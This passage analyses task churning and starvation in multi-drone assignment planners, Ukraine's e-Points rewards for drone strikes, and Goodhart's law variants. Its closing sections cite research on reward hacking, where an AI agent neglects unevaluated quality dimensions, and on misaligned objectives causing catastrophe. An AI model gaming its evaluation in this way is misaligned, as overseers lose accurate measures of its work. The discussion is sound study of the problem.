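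Every task in a vehicle's previous list qualifies for the bonus, including tasks it has not started, even though dropping a target that it would have reached an hour later wastes no flying. Since the formula allows a different bonus for each vehicle and task, a designer could give most of the bonus to the task in progress. Bertuccelli and colleagues let the user tune the bonus, but they were also working on a way to adjust it automatically based on how much the plan had been changing.

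### Fourteen outdoor missions under human supervision

Errors in the targets' values caused the churning in these simulations, but churning also occurred in outdoor flights for a different reason. Kopeikin describes 14 missions in which one operator supervised three or four small aircraft (up to three quadrotors and one fixed-wing aircraft that could take off vertically). Within an area 400 metres square, the aircraft had to find ground targets, track or pretend to destroy them, and clear a safe route for a cargo drone. They used the bundle algorithm to divide up the tasks the operator had approved.

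Operators could pause an aircraft that was having problems. It then held its position and dropped out of the assignment so that others could take its tasks. Operators paused aircraft ten times: three times for churning, three for trouble holding altitude, two for failure to follow waypoints, and once each for communications and hardware problems. They also permanently removed aircraft from missions seven times, never because of churning.

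The worst task swapping came from a wrong model of the battery. The planner assumed that a battery discharges at a steady rate when predicting whether an aircraft had enough charge for a task or should go back to recharge. In flight, the voltage dropped suddenly, levelled off and sometimes rose again, depending on manoeuvres and gusts. An aircraft would take a task, release it to another aircraft to recharge, and then get it back. In one case, this went on for more than three minutes, and the aircraft involved accomplished nothing in that time.

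Suppose a task needs 30 per cent of a full battery. If the estimated charge is 33, 28, 31 and 27 per cent at successive updates, the planner assigns the task, withdraws it, assigns it again and withdraws it again, and each decision is correct for the latest estimate.

Requiring a minimum gain before reassigning a task would probably not have stopped this. If the planner concludes that an aircraft can't finish a task, handing it to one that can appears to gain the task's full value, which would exceed any reasonable threshold. A bonus for keeping the task would not help either if the planner treats the battery limit as a hard constraint.

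The team stopped the churning by ignoring the discharge rate and setting a fixed voltage threshold. Once an aircraft's voltage fell below this threshold, it had to recharge, even if the voltage then recovered. This removed the faulty prediction and made the decision to recharge final. Otherwise, a voltage hovering around the threshold could have caused the same problem. However, a brief voltage dip in a gust can now end a flight early. The planner also no longer checks whether the charge will last for a particular task, so an aircraft just above the threshold may start a long one and have to abandon it. Kopeikin suggests that a more accurate energy model might work better.

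Kopeikin compares three missions in detail. Tracking persistence is the share of a tracking task's existence during which an aircraft was carrying it out. Peak workload is the largest share of any one minute that the operator spent using the controls.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the air | 3, plus 1 simulated | 4 | 4 |
| Churning between tasks | none mentioned | yes | none, after the repair |
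| Other problems | one brief pause for altitude | three failures to follow waypoints, and one sensor aircraft removed | one brief pause for altitude |
| Tracking persistence | 65% | 55% | 85% |
| Operator's peak workload | 47% | 76% | 45% |

Assigning tasks took nearly five times as long in mission 2 as in mission 3, and starting them took 58 per cent longer. The operator used the scheduling tool to change the planner's proposals three times in mission 2 and never in the other two missions.

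The improvement from 55 to 85 per cent can't all be attributed to the repair. Only the two sensor aircraft could track targets, and mission 2 lost one of them, so the other had to do all the tracking. Kopeikin blames both the churning and this loss. Missions 1 and 3 also differed by 20 points, although each had only a brief pause and no reported churning, so differences between missions could account for much of the improvement. The three minutes in which aircraft passed tasks back and forth are better evidence of harm than the averages.

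Aircraft also kept switching between flight paths. The planner would route two aircraft past each other on one side, then switch to the other side when they drifted slightly off course and that way became shorter. Wind, inaccurate steering and late position reports contributed. The switching delayed the aircraft, frustrated the operator and occasionally changed the task assignment, but the planner always resolved it without help. One possible remedy is to separate the aircraft only by altitude, so that neither has to go around the other.

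Neither kind of churning had appeared in the team's earlier simulations or indoor tests. The planner wrongly assumed that batteries discharge steadily, so a simulator built on the same assumption would never reveal the battery problem. Kopeikin concludes that such factors could in principle be simulated, but that they are difficult to identify and reproduce accurately enough without flying outdoors.

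### Slower replanning and minimum gains

Kopeikin also mentions replanning less often as a remedy. In the two-target example, a planner that replans at every update switches the drone about 50 times in 100 updates. If it replans only at every tenth update, it switches the drone 4.5 times, and the drone can always finish a ten-update job. But an emergency then waits more than five updates on average, however urgent it is. A minimum gain delays only small improvements, so it is the better choice if large changes are the ones that matter.

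In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had the planner prompt the operator to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. To test the planner without human corrections, one person flew 27 simulated missions and accepted every plan. The area searched tended to increase with the interval, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

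The increase in searching at longer replanning intervals is not evidence that slower replanning reduced churning. The vehicles searched whenever they had no other task. With longer intervals, new tracking and strike tasks waited longer for approval, which left more time for searching. Cummings and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the increase. The vehicles' own planning software also ran once a second in every condition, and it could swap approved tasks between vehicles without the operator's approval.

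Frequent prompts also take up the operator's attention. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, let 29 people set the interval between prompts with a dial that ranged from 1 to 360 seconds. Missions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly lower system performance. Most operators used the dial but tended to stay near the starting value, so even an adjustable interval needs a sensible default. Those who started at 30 seconds averaged 65 seconds over the mission, compared with 102 for those who started at 120.

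In Clare and colleagues' experiment with adjustable weights, the test bed alerted the operator to a new plan only if it was at least 5 per cent better than the current one. Cummings and colleagues give the figure as 10 per cent. Either threshold spares the operator from reviewing trivial improvements, but it controls only the alerts, so the vehicles can still exchange tasks among themselves.

A threshold set as a percentage of the whole plan's score also grows with the size of the team. For two drones on 10-point targets, the plan totals 20 points, so 5 per cent is one point, which noise can often exceed. For 20 drones on the same kind of target, 5 per cent is 10 points, so the rule would suppress an alert even if one drone could nearly double its score. A threshold for each vehicle would avoid this, and the designer could base it on the measurement errors and the flying that a switch would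 waste.

Better estimates can reduce churning without a threshold. In the two-target example, the planner uses only the latest measurement. If it averaged all its measurements, the drone would switch about 1.3 times in ten plans instead of 4.5, and the averages would get more accurate over time. But averaging would also slow the response if a target's value really changed, so it involves the same compromise as the other remedies. It also works only against errors that vary from one measurement to the next, so it would not have helped with the battery, where the model was wrong.

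### Reopening part of the plan, and stable matching

More recent work limits how much of the plan can change. Alqefari and Menai (2025), in *A Hybrid Method to Solve the Multi-UAV Dynamic Task Assignment Problem*, cluster tasks by location and assign a group of drones to each cluster. When a new task appears, an idle drone in the cluster takes it. If none is idle, the drones nearest the new task each release some of their tasks that are far away and contribute little to the total. Those drones then auction the released tasks and the new one among themselves, and all other assignments stay the same.

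In the illustration, two drones release two tasks each, so only five tasks are open to change. A drone keeps its current job in most cases, because it releases its farthest tasks first and is usually close to the current one. The method also runs only after a definite event, such as a new task or a failed drone, so a small change in a target's measured value would not trigger it.

If new tasks keep appearing, drones may release the same distant task repeatedly and never reach it, in which case this remedy for churning would cause starvation. Alqefari and Menai report better efficiency and responsiveness than existing methods, but these measures don't count how often drones changed tasks. Their model also leaves out battery limits, so it could not have produced the churning that halted work in Kopeikin's missions.

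Stable matching sounds like a more direct solution. Ayegba (2025), in a thesis on assigning students to projects, defines a matching as stable if no student and lecturer would both prefer a different arrangement. For drones, the method would match vehicles with tasks, using a ranking of the tasks for each vehicle and of the vehicles for each task. In the thesis *Task Assignment in Variable Capacity Drone Swarms Using Dynamically Stable Matching*, Ventresca (2025) applied such a method to a swarm searching an area. Ventresca found it a viable alternative to auctions in computation speed and solution quality, but left its performance with larger swarms and areas for further research.

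In Ayegba's sense, however, a matching is stable only for one set of rankings, and a different matching may become the stable one when the rankings change. With one drone and two equal targets, the stable matching sends the drone to whichever target it currently ranks first. If the drone ranks them by the latest noisy measurement, it still switches 4.5 times in ten plans.

Assignments can also change the rankings. *Computing offloading in hierarchical aerial computing based on matching games* deals with this problem for drones that pass computing jobs to one another, where each decision can change which partners the others prefer. For drones that have to fly to their tasks, the rankings would also have to account for the effort wasted in switching, for instance by moving a drone's current task up its list.

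## Ukraine's points for drone strikes

In most of the earlier cases, software assigned tasks to vehicles. Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called e-Points, military units pick their own targets, and the government rewards each confirmed strike with points that units can exchange for equipment. The point values act as weights, but no solver maximises the total, so their effect depends on how people respond to them.

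Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and now the defence minister, proposed the scheme in 2023. *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare* (Shuster, 2025) reports that senior officers rejected the idea until President Zelensky ordered them to adopt it. The programme began in August 2024.

### How a strike pays for a drone

A unit uploads video of a strike to Delta, the armed forces' system for sharing battlefield information. Analysts in Kyiv check the video, decide whether the strike damaged or destroyed the target, and award the points. The unit can spend them at Brave1 Market, an online shop that belongs to the government agency Brave1. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, the shop lists more than 1,600 products, and the Ministry of Defence pays the manufacturers.

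In 2025 a unit needed 43 points to get a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone with six rotors, according to Shuster. That took eight infantry kills when each earned 6 points, and four when each earned 12. Destroying a tank earned 40 points, almost enough for a Vampire.

Fedorov told the BBC that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part. But *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reports that many units got only a fifth of their drones through the programme and relied on state deliveries and donations for the rest.

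### Point values from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Infantryman killed | Tank destroyed | Drone operator killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spring 2025 | 2, 3 or 4 | not reported | not reported |
| Spring 2025 | 6 | 40 | not reported |
| Mid-2025 | 6 or 12 | 40, or possibly less | 3.2 |
| Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | 12 | not reported | 25 |
| Spring and summer 2026 | 12 | 40 | 24 |

Officials disagree about how many points an infantryman was worth early on. Brave1 told the BBC that the value had risen from 2 points to 6, while Fedorov told Shuster that it had risen from 4 to 6. Shevko gives a starting value of 3. All three could be right if the value changed more than once.

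Shevko's article, published in June 2025, describes the rise to 12 points as recent, but the Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) dates it to autumn 2025. Fedorov's account supports the later date. After the March 2026 results, he said that infantry had become a priority "six months ago", the Kyiv Independent reported. Since Shevko's article predates that autumn, there may have been an earlier rise that officials reversed or applied only to some units. Wounding a soldier earns fewer points than killing one, 8 according to NDTV.

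Officials downgraded tanks because Ukraine had already destroyed so many, according to *Ukraine Has Changed Drone Pilots' Priorities, Targeting Moscow's Drone Operators* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Business Insider report. Yet Brave1's director later gave the old values of 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for immobilising one (Petrov, *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*). Officials may have lowered the value and then restored it, or tanks may have lost value only relative to infantry. A destroyed tank was worth as much as 20 infantrymen when each earned 2 points, but only a little more than three when each earned 12. In August 2026, *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* (Mills) still listed 12 points for a soldier and 20 for a damaged tank.

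Sources disagree most about the points for killing a drone operator. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, told Shevko that it earned 3.2 points. DroneXL (2026) gives an earlier value of 25. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that in spring 2026 the ministry set the value at double that of an infantryman, which would make it 24 points. The government now keeps the full list of values secret, so outsiders can't check which figures are right.

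### How a score table changes a crew's choice

Suppose a crew has one drone left and can see a tank and an infantryman. The drone has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the tank and a 50 per cent chance of killing the infantryman. The tank is worth 40 points, so attacking it earns 4 points on average. Attacking the infantryman earns an average of 1 point if he is worth 2, 3 points if he is worth 6, and 6 points if he is worth 12. A crew interested only in points would attack the tank unless the infantryman was worth more than 8 points, which is the same kind of threshold as the patrol's in the first example.

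Across hundreds of crews, the switch would be more gradual, because their chances of destroying the tank differ. A crew with a 5 per cent chance would turn to infantry once a soldier was worth more than 4 points, while a crew with a 20 per cent chance would do so only above 16 points. Crews also care about more than points, such as whether the soldier is walking towards their own trench.

A planner's weights matter only relative to each other, but the overall level of the point values matters too. Doubling every point value lets units order twice as much equipment, unless Brave1 Market also doubles its prices.

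### What soldiers and critics say has gone wrong

Shevko's opinion article gives the fullest account of the distortions. It quotes several soldiers by name, but some of its most serious allegations have no source. For example, it alleges that crews sometimes chased armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close, but it names no unit, place or witness.

After heated debate at a monthly briefing led by the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the high command raised the value of infantry to 6 points, which is consistent with the allegation. But Brave1 gave the BBC a different reason: Russia had started sending small groups forward on foot or by motorcycle, so each soldier mattered more than before. Commanders evidently wanted to change how crews chose their targets, which meets the test for an unintended plan, but the old values may have been reasonable when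 officials set them.

The complaint that strikes without video don't count has better support. Denys N., a drone pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told Shevko that a unit needs footage from the attacking drone and from a second drone that confirms the result. The Washington Post also reports that officials require at least two videos. Denys said his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but that one of the two recordings is often missing. At 6 points each, the infantrymen alone would have earned 66 points, enough for a Vampire. A soldier from the 411th regiment said his crews flew 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines on missions that earned no points because nobody could confirm the results.

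A unit can reduce these losses by sending a second drone to film, but that drone then can't direct artillery or look for the next attack. Accepting weaker evidence could also reduce them, but the founder of one drone unit told Shuster that the video requirement stopped units from inflating their results. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), a legal analysis, says the recordings could also help investigators examine possible war crimes. It warns, however, that units may withhold footage of questionable strikes, or attack on poor information to earn points.

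The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. A soldier it calls Dymytro complained that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Attacking a disabled tank can be useful if the Russians might otherwise recover and repair it, but it is a waste if the tank is beyond repair and the drone could have stopped an attack elsewhere. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) uses Goodhart's law to predict duplicate strikes and neglect of less visible tasks, but offers no examples from the front.

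Shevko is the main source for two other allegations, that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours and that some moved drones out of quiet sectors and left positions vulnerable. A software developer quoted in the article worries that quiet sectors could lose supplies because their units had few recent kills. The rules could plausibly have this effect, but the developer was not reporting that it had happened.

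### Do well-equipped units pull further ahead?

Denys compared the programme to football's Premier League, in which a team without good starting equipment can never catch up. For example, suppose two equally skilled units have 100 and 20 drones. If the ministry divides another 60 drones equally, the units will have 130 and 50. If it divides them by points, and the units earned points in proportion to their drones, they will have 150 and 30, so the better-equipped unit keeps its five-to-one advantage. That unit can increase its advantage if it also has more spare drones to film its strikes.

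Petrov reports that units received 914,101 points in May, apparently in 2026. The top two, a special operations centre of the security service and a drone brigade known as Madyar's Birds, earned about 18 per cent of them. This is a large share, but both are big organisations, and the figure doesn't measure points per drone or per soldier.

Sending more drones to a highly skilled unit may also be the right decision. If its crews destroy twice as much with each drone, an equal division wastes some of that skill. The advantage shrinks if each extra drone adds less than the last, as happens when a planner sends many weapons to the same target. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* reports that half of the top ten units in January and February 2025 were virtually unknown to the public. A member of one lesser-known brigade said its drone teams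 no longer needed to raise money from donors. The article appeared in UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, and a little-known unit isn't necessarily poorly equipped.

Earning points also doesn't guarantee timely delivery. Fedorov told Shuster that orders arrived in about ten days on average. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone assault company, told Shevko in June 2025 that her company had been waiting for delivery since January.

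### The case for the points

Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone unit, blames selfish commanders for the distortions and says they are a minority. He told Shevko about a joint operation with a National Guard brigade in which they destroyed three vehicles. Both units had a claim to one of them, and each commander insisted that the other take the credit.

The anecdote is evidence that competition for points doesn't always prevent cooperation. But Fedorenko has an interest in defending the programme. His unit finished sixth in the 2025 rankings, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). His argument is also a problem for the designers, who can change the points far more easily than they can replace commanders.

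Another defence is that orders take precedence. Fedorov told the BBC that the foundation is always military strategy, and a crew under orders to defend a trench can't leave to hunt tanks. To the extent that this is true, it limits both the damage a badly chosen point value can do and the benefits of the system, since points can influence only the choices that orders leave open.

Later accounts are more favourable. *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026), another Business Insider repost, cites Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, who said that units had once focused on infantry and tanks right in front of them, but that revised point values now encouraged them to attack harder targets, including barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres away. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, agreed that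 the points were changing what soldiers attacked, and said the new targets fitted the general staff's strategy better. He also called the points a "lifeline" for his unit, so he isn't a neutral witness. Stepanenko, an outside observer, described the points as only one of several reasons for Ukraine's recent progress.

Pavlo Yelizarov commands Lasar's Group, a top drone unit that at first refused to take part. He told Shuster that the programme had made drone warfare more efficient, but that publishing the best units' names helped the Russians decide whom to attack. His group joined anyway and regularly appeared on the leaderboard.

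In a 2026 article in *International Politics*, Murphy argues that the programme is best understood as an innovation in procurement and logistics. On that view, it is fairer to compare the programme with units' previous supply system than with a perfect allocation of drones. A platoon commander told Kabachynskyi that the old practice of distributing drones evenly could not keep up with demand. A points system could therefore misdirect some strikes and still do more good than harm.

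### Repeated repricing

Officials have responded to problems by changing point values and rewarding more tasks. By September 2025 they had raised the points for shooting down Russian drones. That month the government began awarding points for supply runs by ground robots, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. Evacuating the wounded by robot has earned points since December.

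According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*, the programme added snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence teams in March 2026, along with a multiplier for innovative uses of uncrewed systems. It had already added reconnaissance. In spring 2026 the ministry also removed the distance limit on rewards for finding drone crews.

The original rules gave points only for strikes, so a unit that found a tank and told its neighbour where to hit it earned nothing, just as a drone in an auction earns nothing for relaying another drone's video. Awarding points for reconnaissance gives units a reason to share what they find. But officials have to set a value for each new task and decide what counts as proof, and it is harder to judge from video whether an action was innovative than whether a target was destroyed.

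Changing the points for one target can also draw drones away from others. After infantry rose to 12 points, Karpiuk complained that crews no longer had an incentive to hunt the air-defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive drones. In December 2025, nearly 40 per cent of successful attacks by Ukraine's strategic drone crews were on infantry (Low, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Target Russian Infantry As Armor Has Been Destroyed*). Their commander, Robert Brovdi, said they were striking troops an average of only 1.44 kilometres from the front line. This may have been a poor use of crews who could reach much farther, or a sensible response to Russian soldiers slipping through the lines.

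A Russian blogger noticed a similar trade-off after Brovdi took command of Ukraine's drone forces. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests*, he said that the Ukrainians were hunting drone crews and putting less pressure on Russian logistics. He attributed the change to Brovdi rather than to the points. In January 2026, Ukraine's ministry announced plans for a multiplier based on strike distance, intended to target Russian logistics and drone crews.

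Raising the points for a target also costs money. Fedorov reported 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. If each counted as a kill, the rise from 6 points to 12 would have added 211,800 points that month. At the 2025 price, those points would buy about 4,900 Vampires, more than the factory's capacity, which Shuster put at around 4,000 a month. The ministry would have to spend more, raise prices in points or let units wait longer.

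Changing a task's point value works only after someone has noticed that the task is neglected, and by then a quiet sector may already be under attack. Commanders could protect quiet sectors sooner by ordering a minimum number of drones to stay in each sector and letting units pursue points with the rest.

### Separating the points from the war

Fedorov's strongest evidence is that the number of Russians killed doubled within a month of the rise from 4 points to 6. The speed suggests that the points had some effect, but at least part of the increase could have come from better record-keeping. If crews had been filming half of their kills and then started filming all of them, the official count would have doubled even if no more Russians had died.

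Officials also raise the points for infantry when infantry attacks become more common, so kills would rise along with the points even if crews ignored the table. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to increase in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less natural cover, and the rise to 12 points came in autumn. The Associated Press (2026) attributes Ukraine's drone breakthrough early in 2026 to SpaceX cutting off Russian forces' unauthorised access to its Starlink satellite service. A battalion commander says in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* that there are also cash rewards.

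The published totals are hard to interpret because the higher numbers after autumn fit both Fedorov's claim and the other explanations. Drones killed or seriously wounded about 240,000 soldiers in 2025, an average of 20,000 a month. The monthly figure was about 35,000 in December, 35,300 in March and 35,200 in April, then fell to 31,530 in May, according to Online.UA (2026).

Soldiers made up about 29 per cent of the targets hit in 2025. In 2026 their share fell to about 21 per cent, based on totals in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), even though infantry were worth more points than they had been for most of 2025. Crews may have switched to other targets, or the ministry may have been counting more kinds of strikes.

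A better test would use cases where a crew could see both infantry and a vehicle but had time to attack only one. If crews chose infantry more often immediately after its value rose, the larger number of infantry at the front could not explain the change. The ministry could also introduce a new value in randomly chosen sectors a few weeks before the others. Commanders might reasonably refuse to keep a value they believed was wrong, but even a short delay would provide a comparison.

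Analysts could use the same records to test some of the complaints. They could count strikes on vehicles that were already disabled, compare how many drones remained in quiet sectors before and after a change in point values, or check whether infantry reached Ukrainian positions while nearby crews were attacking vehicles. The records would not include strikes that nobody filmed, so the ministry would need flight logs or unit reports for those.

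## Whether these failures are Goodhart effects or specification gaming

Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on monetary policy, clearly applies to Ukrainian drone crews, who know what earns points and can change what they do. It is less clear whether it applies to a planner that sends eight drones to one target. The answer matters in practice because a measure can fail in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

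In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants.

| Variant | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error | Churning |
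| Extremal | Optimisation leads outside the range where the score was accurate | Massing |
| Causal | An action on the measure, or on something connected to it, changes what it indicates | Filming more strikes |
| Adversarial | Another party with different goals exploits the score | Claiming another unit's hit |

### Churning and the highest of many readings

Suppose 20 targets are each worth 10 points, and a sensor measures their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 readings will be, on average, about 1.87 points too high. This average excess is about 0.56 points with two targets and 2.51 with 100.

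*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies how language-model systems choose among proposed changes to themselves, gives a general formula. If the errors average zero, the best-measured of *K* options overstates its true value by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the readings, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of *K* standard normal draws. In the example none of the variance is real, so the result is 1 × 1 × 1.87. If the true values varied as much as the errors, the top reading would overstate by 1.32 points. But the chosen target would also really be worth 1.32 points more than the average one, so choosing by noisy readings would still be worthwhile.

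When the targets are equal, the error does harm only by making the drone turn around at a later update, which is more likely with more targets. A drone that switches only for an apparent gain of more than 1 point does so at 24 per cent of updates with two targets and at 77 per cent with 20. A minimum gain that works in a small test may therefore fail in a larger mission.

Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid the regressional variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest variant to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule corrects the overstatement by pulling each reading towards the average, and noisier readings further, but it can't reveal which target is really best.

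For example, suppose targets are worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A distant camera with a typical error of 2 points gives one target 12, and a close camera with a typical error of 0.5 gives another 11. Pulling each reading toward the average according to its noise gives 10.4 and 10.8, so the planner should choose the target with the lower reading. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always choosing the highest reading can do far worse than the best possible rule, even if the errors average zero. It proposes adjusting each reading by an offset that depends only on that item's own noise. If every reading is equally noisy, neither correction changes the ranking, and the drone still needs a minimum gain for switching targets.

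Normally distributed errors are a mild case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the measure and the goal become less correlated among the highest scores but the goal keeps improving. They prove that the effect is benign when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. If the goal rarely takes extreme values but the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, the highest scores come mostly from errors.

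Suppose recognition software mistakes one object in 100 for a missile launcher worth 100 points, and there are no real launchers. The chance that a misidentified object tops the list is 18 per cent with 20 objects in view and 99 per cent with 500, so searching a larger area makes the planner's first choice worse. If the mistakes are random, the drone flies to an object of ordinary value, much as in the weak form. If decoys cause the mistakes, the highest-scoring objects are worthless, as in the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form also relies on large errors going together with low true values.

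### Massing and scores used outside their range

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two kinds. In one, the model is too simple but works well enough within the observed range. In the other, the real relationship changes beyond some point.

Massing drones on a target under a linear score is the simple-model kind. The score is exact for the first drone and nearly right for several drones that rarely hit. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of hitting, eight drones have a 7.7 per cent chance of destroying the target, and their linear score is 8 per cent of its value. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the score for eight drones is four times the target's value. Tests that never sent more than one drone to a target would not expose the error.

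The error matters because the planner optimises the score. In the eight-drone example, raising the linear score from 184 to 280 raises the true value from 108 points to 114, but raising it to its maximum of 400 lowers the true value to 99.6. Someone who knew nothing about the targets' values and divided the drones as evenly as possible would average 103. Massing is therefore the clearest Goodhart effect among the planner cases. SIOP-62 fits less well, since its planners stacked weapons only until they reached a required probability.

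The radio links in the MIT simulations, which a second video stream could overload, are closer to the second kind.

Starvation can also be an extremal Goodhart effect. A value of 1 point may be right for photographing a culvert that a drone photographed yesterday, but too low for one that nobody has seen for three months. The planner moves the culvert outside the range where that value was right by repeatedly passing it over. If a new photograph is no more useful after three months than after a day, there is no Goodhart effect, and the planner is only rationing scarce vehicles.

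### Strike videos and other ways to act on a measure

Causal effects arise when people use a measure to choose an action that then changes what the measure indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speed to place windmills, when enough windmills will change the wind. An excessive relay incentive had a similar result in Kopeikin's simulations because it changed the plans on which the planner had based the relays.

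Ukraine's strike videos are a mixed case. A video normally exists because a strike took place, so counting videos is a reasonable way to count strikes. But a unit can earn more points by sending a second drone to film, which adds videos without adding damage.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "metric manipulation" for cases where the person in charge of a measure changes it directly, and they class it as causal. In Ukraine, the ministry sets the points and the units respond, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme the filming is an adversarial variant called a "cobra effect". The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The mechanism is still causal, because the units find a way to raise the measure that its designers had treated as fixed.

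In this scheme, an adversary only needs a different goal. "Adversarial" may be a harsh word for units that want to win the same war as the ministry, but it applies because each unit also wants drones for itself. The complaints about units claiming each other's hits and striking disabled vehicles are what we would expect under this variant. An enemy who builds decoys because he knows that the planner favours tanks would also count as an adversary.

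An online commentary, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. The two examples support this objection. The ministry can deal with false claims by changing how it rewards its own units, but it has no such influence over an enemy building decoys. It has to get better at recognizing the decoys or keep the scores secret.

### What happens to goals that the score leaves out

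The relay that no drone would fly doesn't quite fit any of the four variants, because its value was missing from the bids. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person is better off whenever any of them increases. Limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together, and each has a minimum. A machine maximises an objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the others.

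If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a commander has nine flying hours to divide among mapping, tracking and relaying. She values each activity at the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The planner uses the same formula but multiplies the value of relaying by a weight.

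| Weight of relaying | Hours of mapping | Hours of tracking | Hours of relaying | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 0.05 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 0.01 | 4.35 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 |

The theorem covers only the last row. It also doesn't show that the outcome is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it "may not even be suboptimal". If the vehicles had previously spent all nine hours relaying, the commander's value would have been 3, so even a planner that ignored relaying would have raised it.

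A second theorem gives conditions under which the person must end up below any given level of well-being, however low. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. These conditions hold, for example, if the benefit of raising each attribute, relative to the resources it takes, keeps falling towards zero. In the illustration, the commander's loss is limited because relaying can't fall below zero hours. The loss would be much greater if an aircraft that lost contact usually crashed.

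Relaying without an incentive fits the first theorem well. A drone's own score has no term for relaying, so relaying gets the minimum allocation, zero vehicles. However, the attributes in the theorem only compete for resources, while a relay also makes a scored task possible, so the theorem describes the individual bidder better than the team.

A patrol with a weight of 1 is not an omitted goal. As the third row shows, an activity with a small positive weight can get a little time if its first minutes are valuable enough. The patrol gets nothing because vehicles are indivisible and the planner simply adds up task values.

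Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, deal with both situations. In their preprint, an AI agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated ones. If effort is equally productive in every dimension, it also puts too little into those that the evaluation covers but weights too lightly relative to the rest. Every dimension gets some effort if the return from the first small amount is extremely high, as it is when returns grow with the square root of effort. Otherwise some may get none. The agent also gives the true objective some weight of its own, whereas a planner gives it none, so planners are an extreme case of the model.

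*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 review by Neth criticized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's restriction to omitted goals, arguing that a proxy can include every attribute and still be too simple. A linear weapon score is such a proxy, since it includes every target and gets only the shape of the value wrong.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The machine's values match people's for three of them, but it ranks the setting that causes a crash highest. There are 45 ways to divide eight identical drones among three targets, so a single wrong score could be enough if it ranked the worst division highest. This is a worst case, and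 the theorem does not establish how often such errors occur.

They recommend designs that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. The original four tasks and three vehicles allow four full plans, worth 24, 19, 17 and 15 points. A planner that chose at random between the best two would fly the patrol half the time and lose 2.5 points on average. This would end the starvation without anyone having to find the right weight. But it would abandon the 6-point task half the time, even when that task was urgent.

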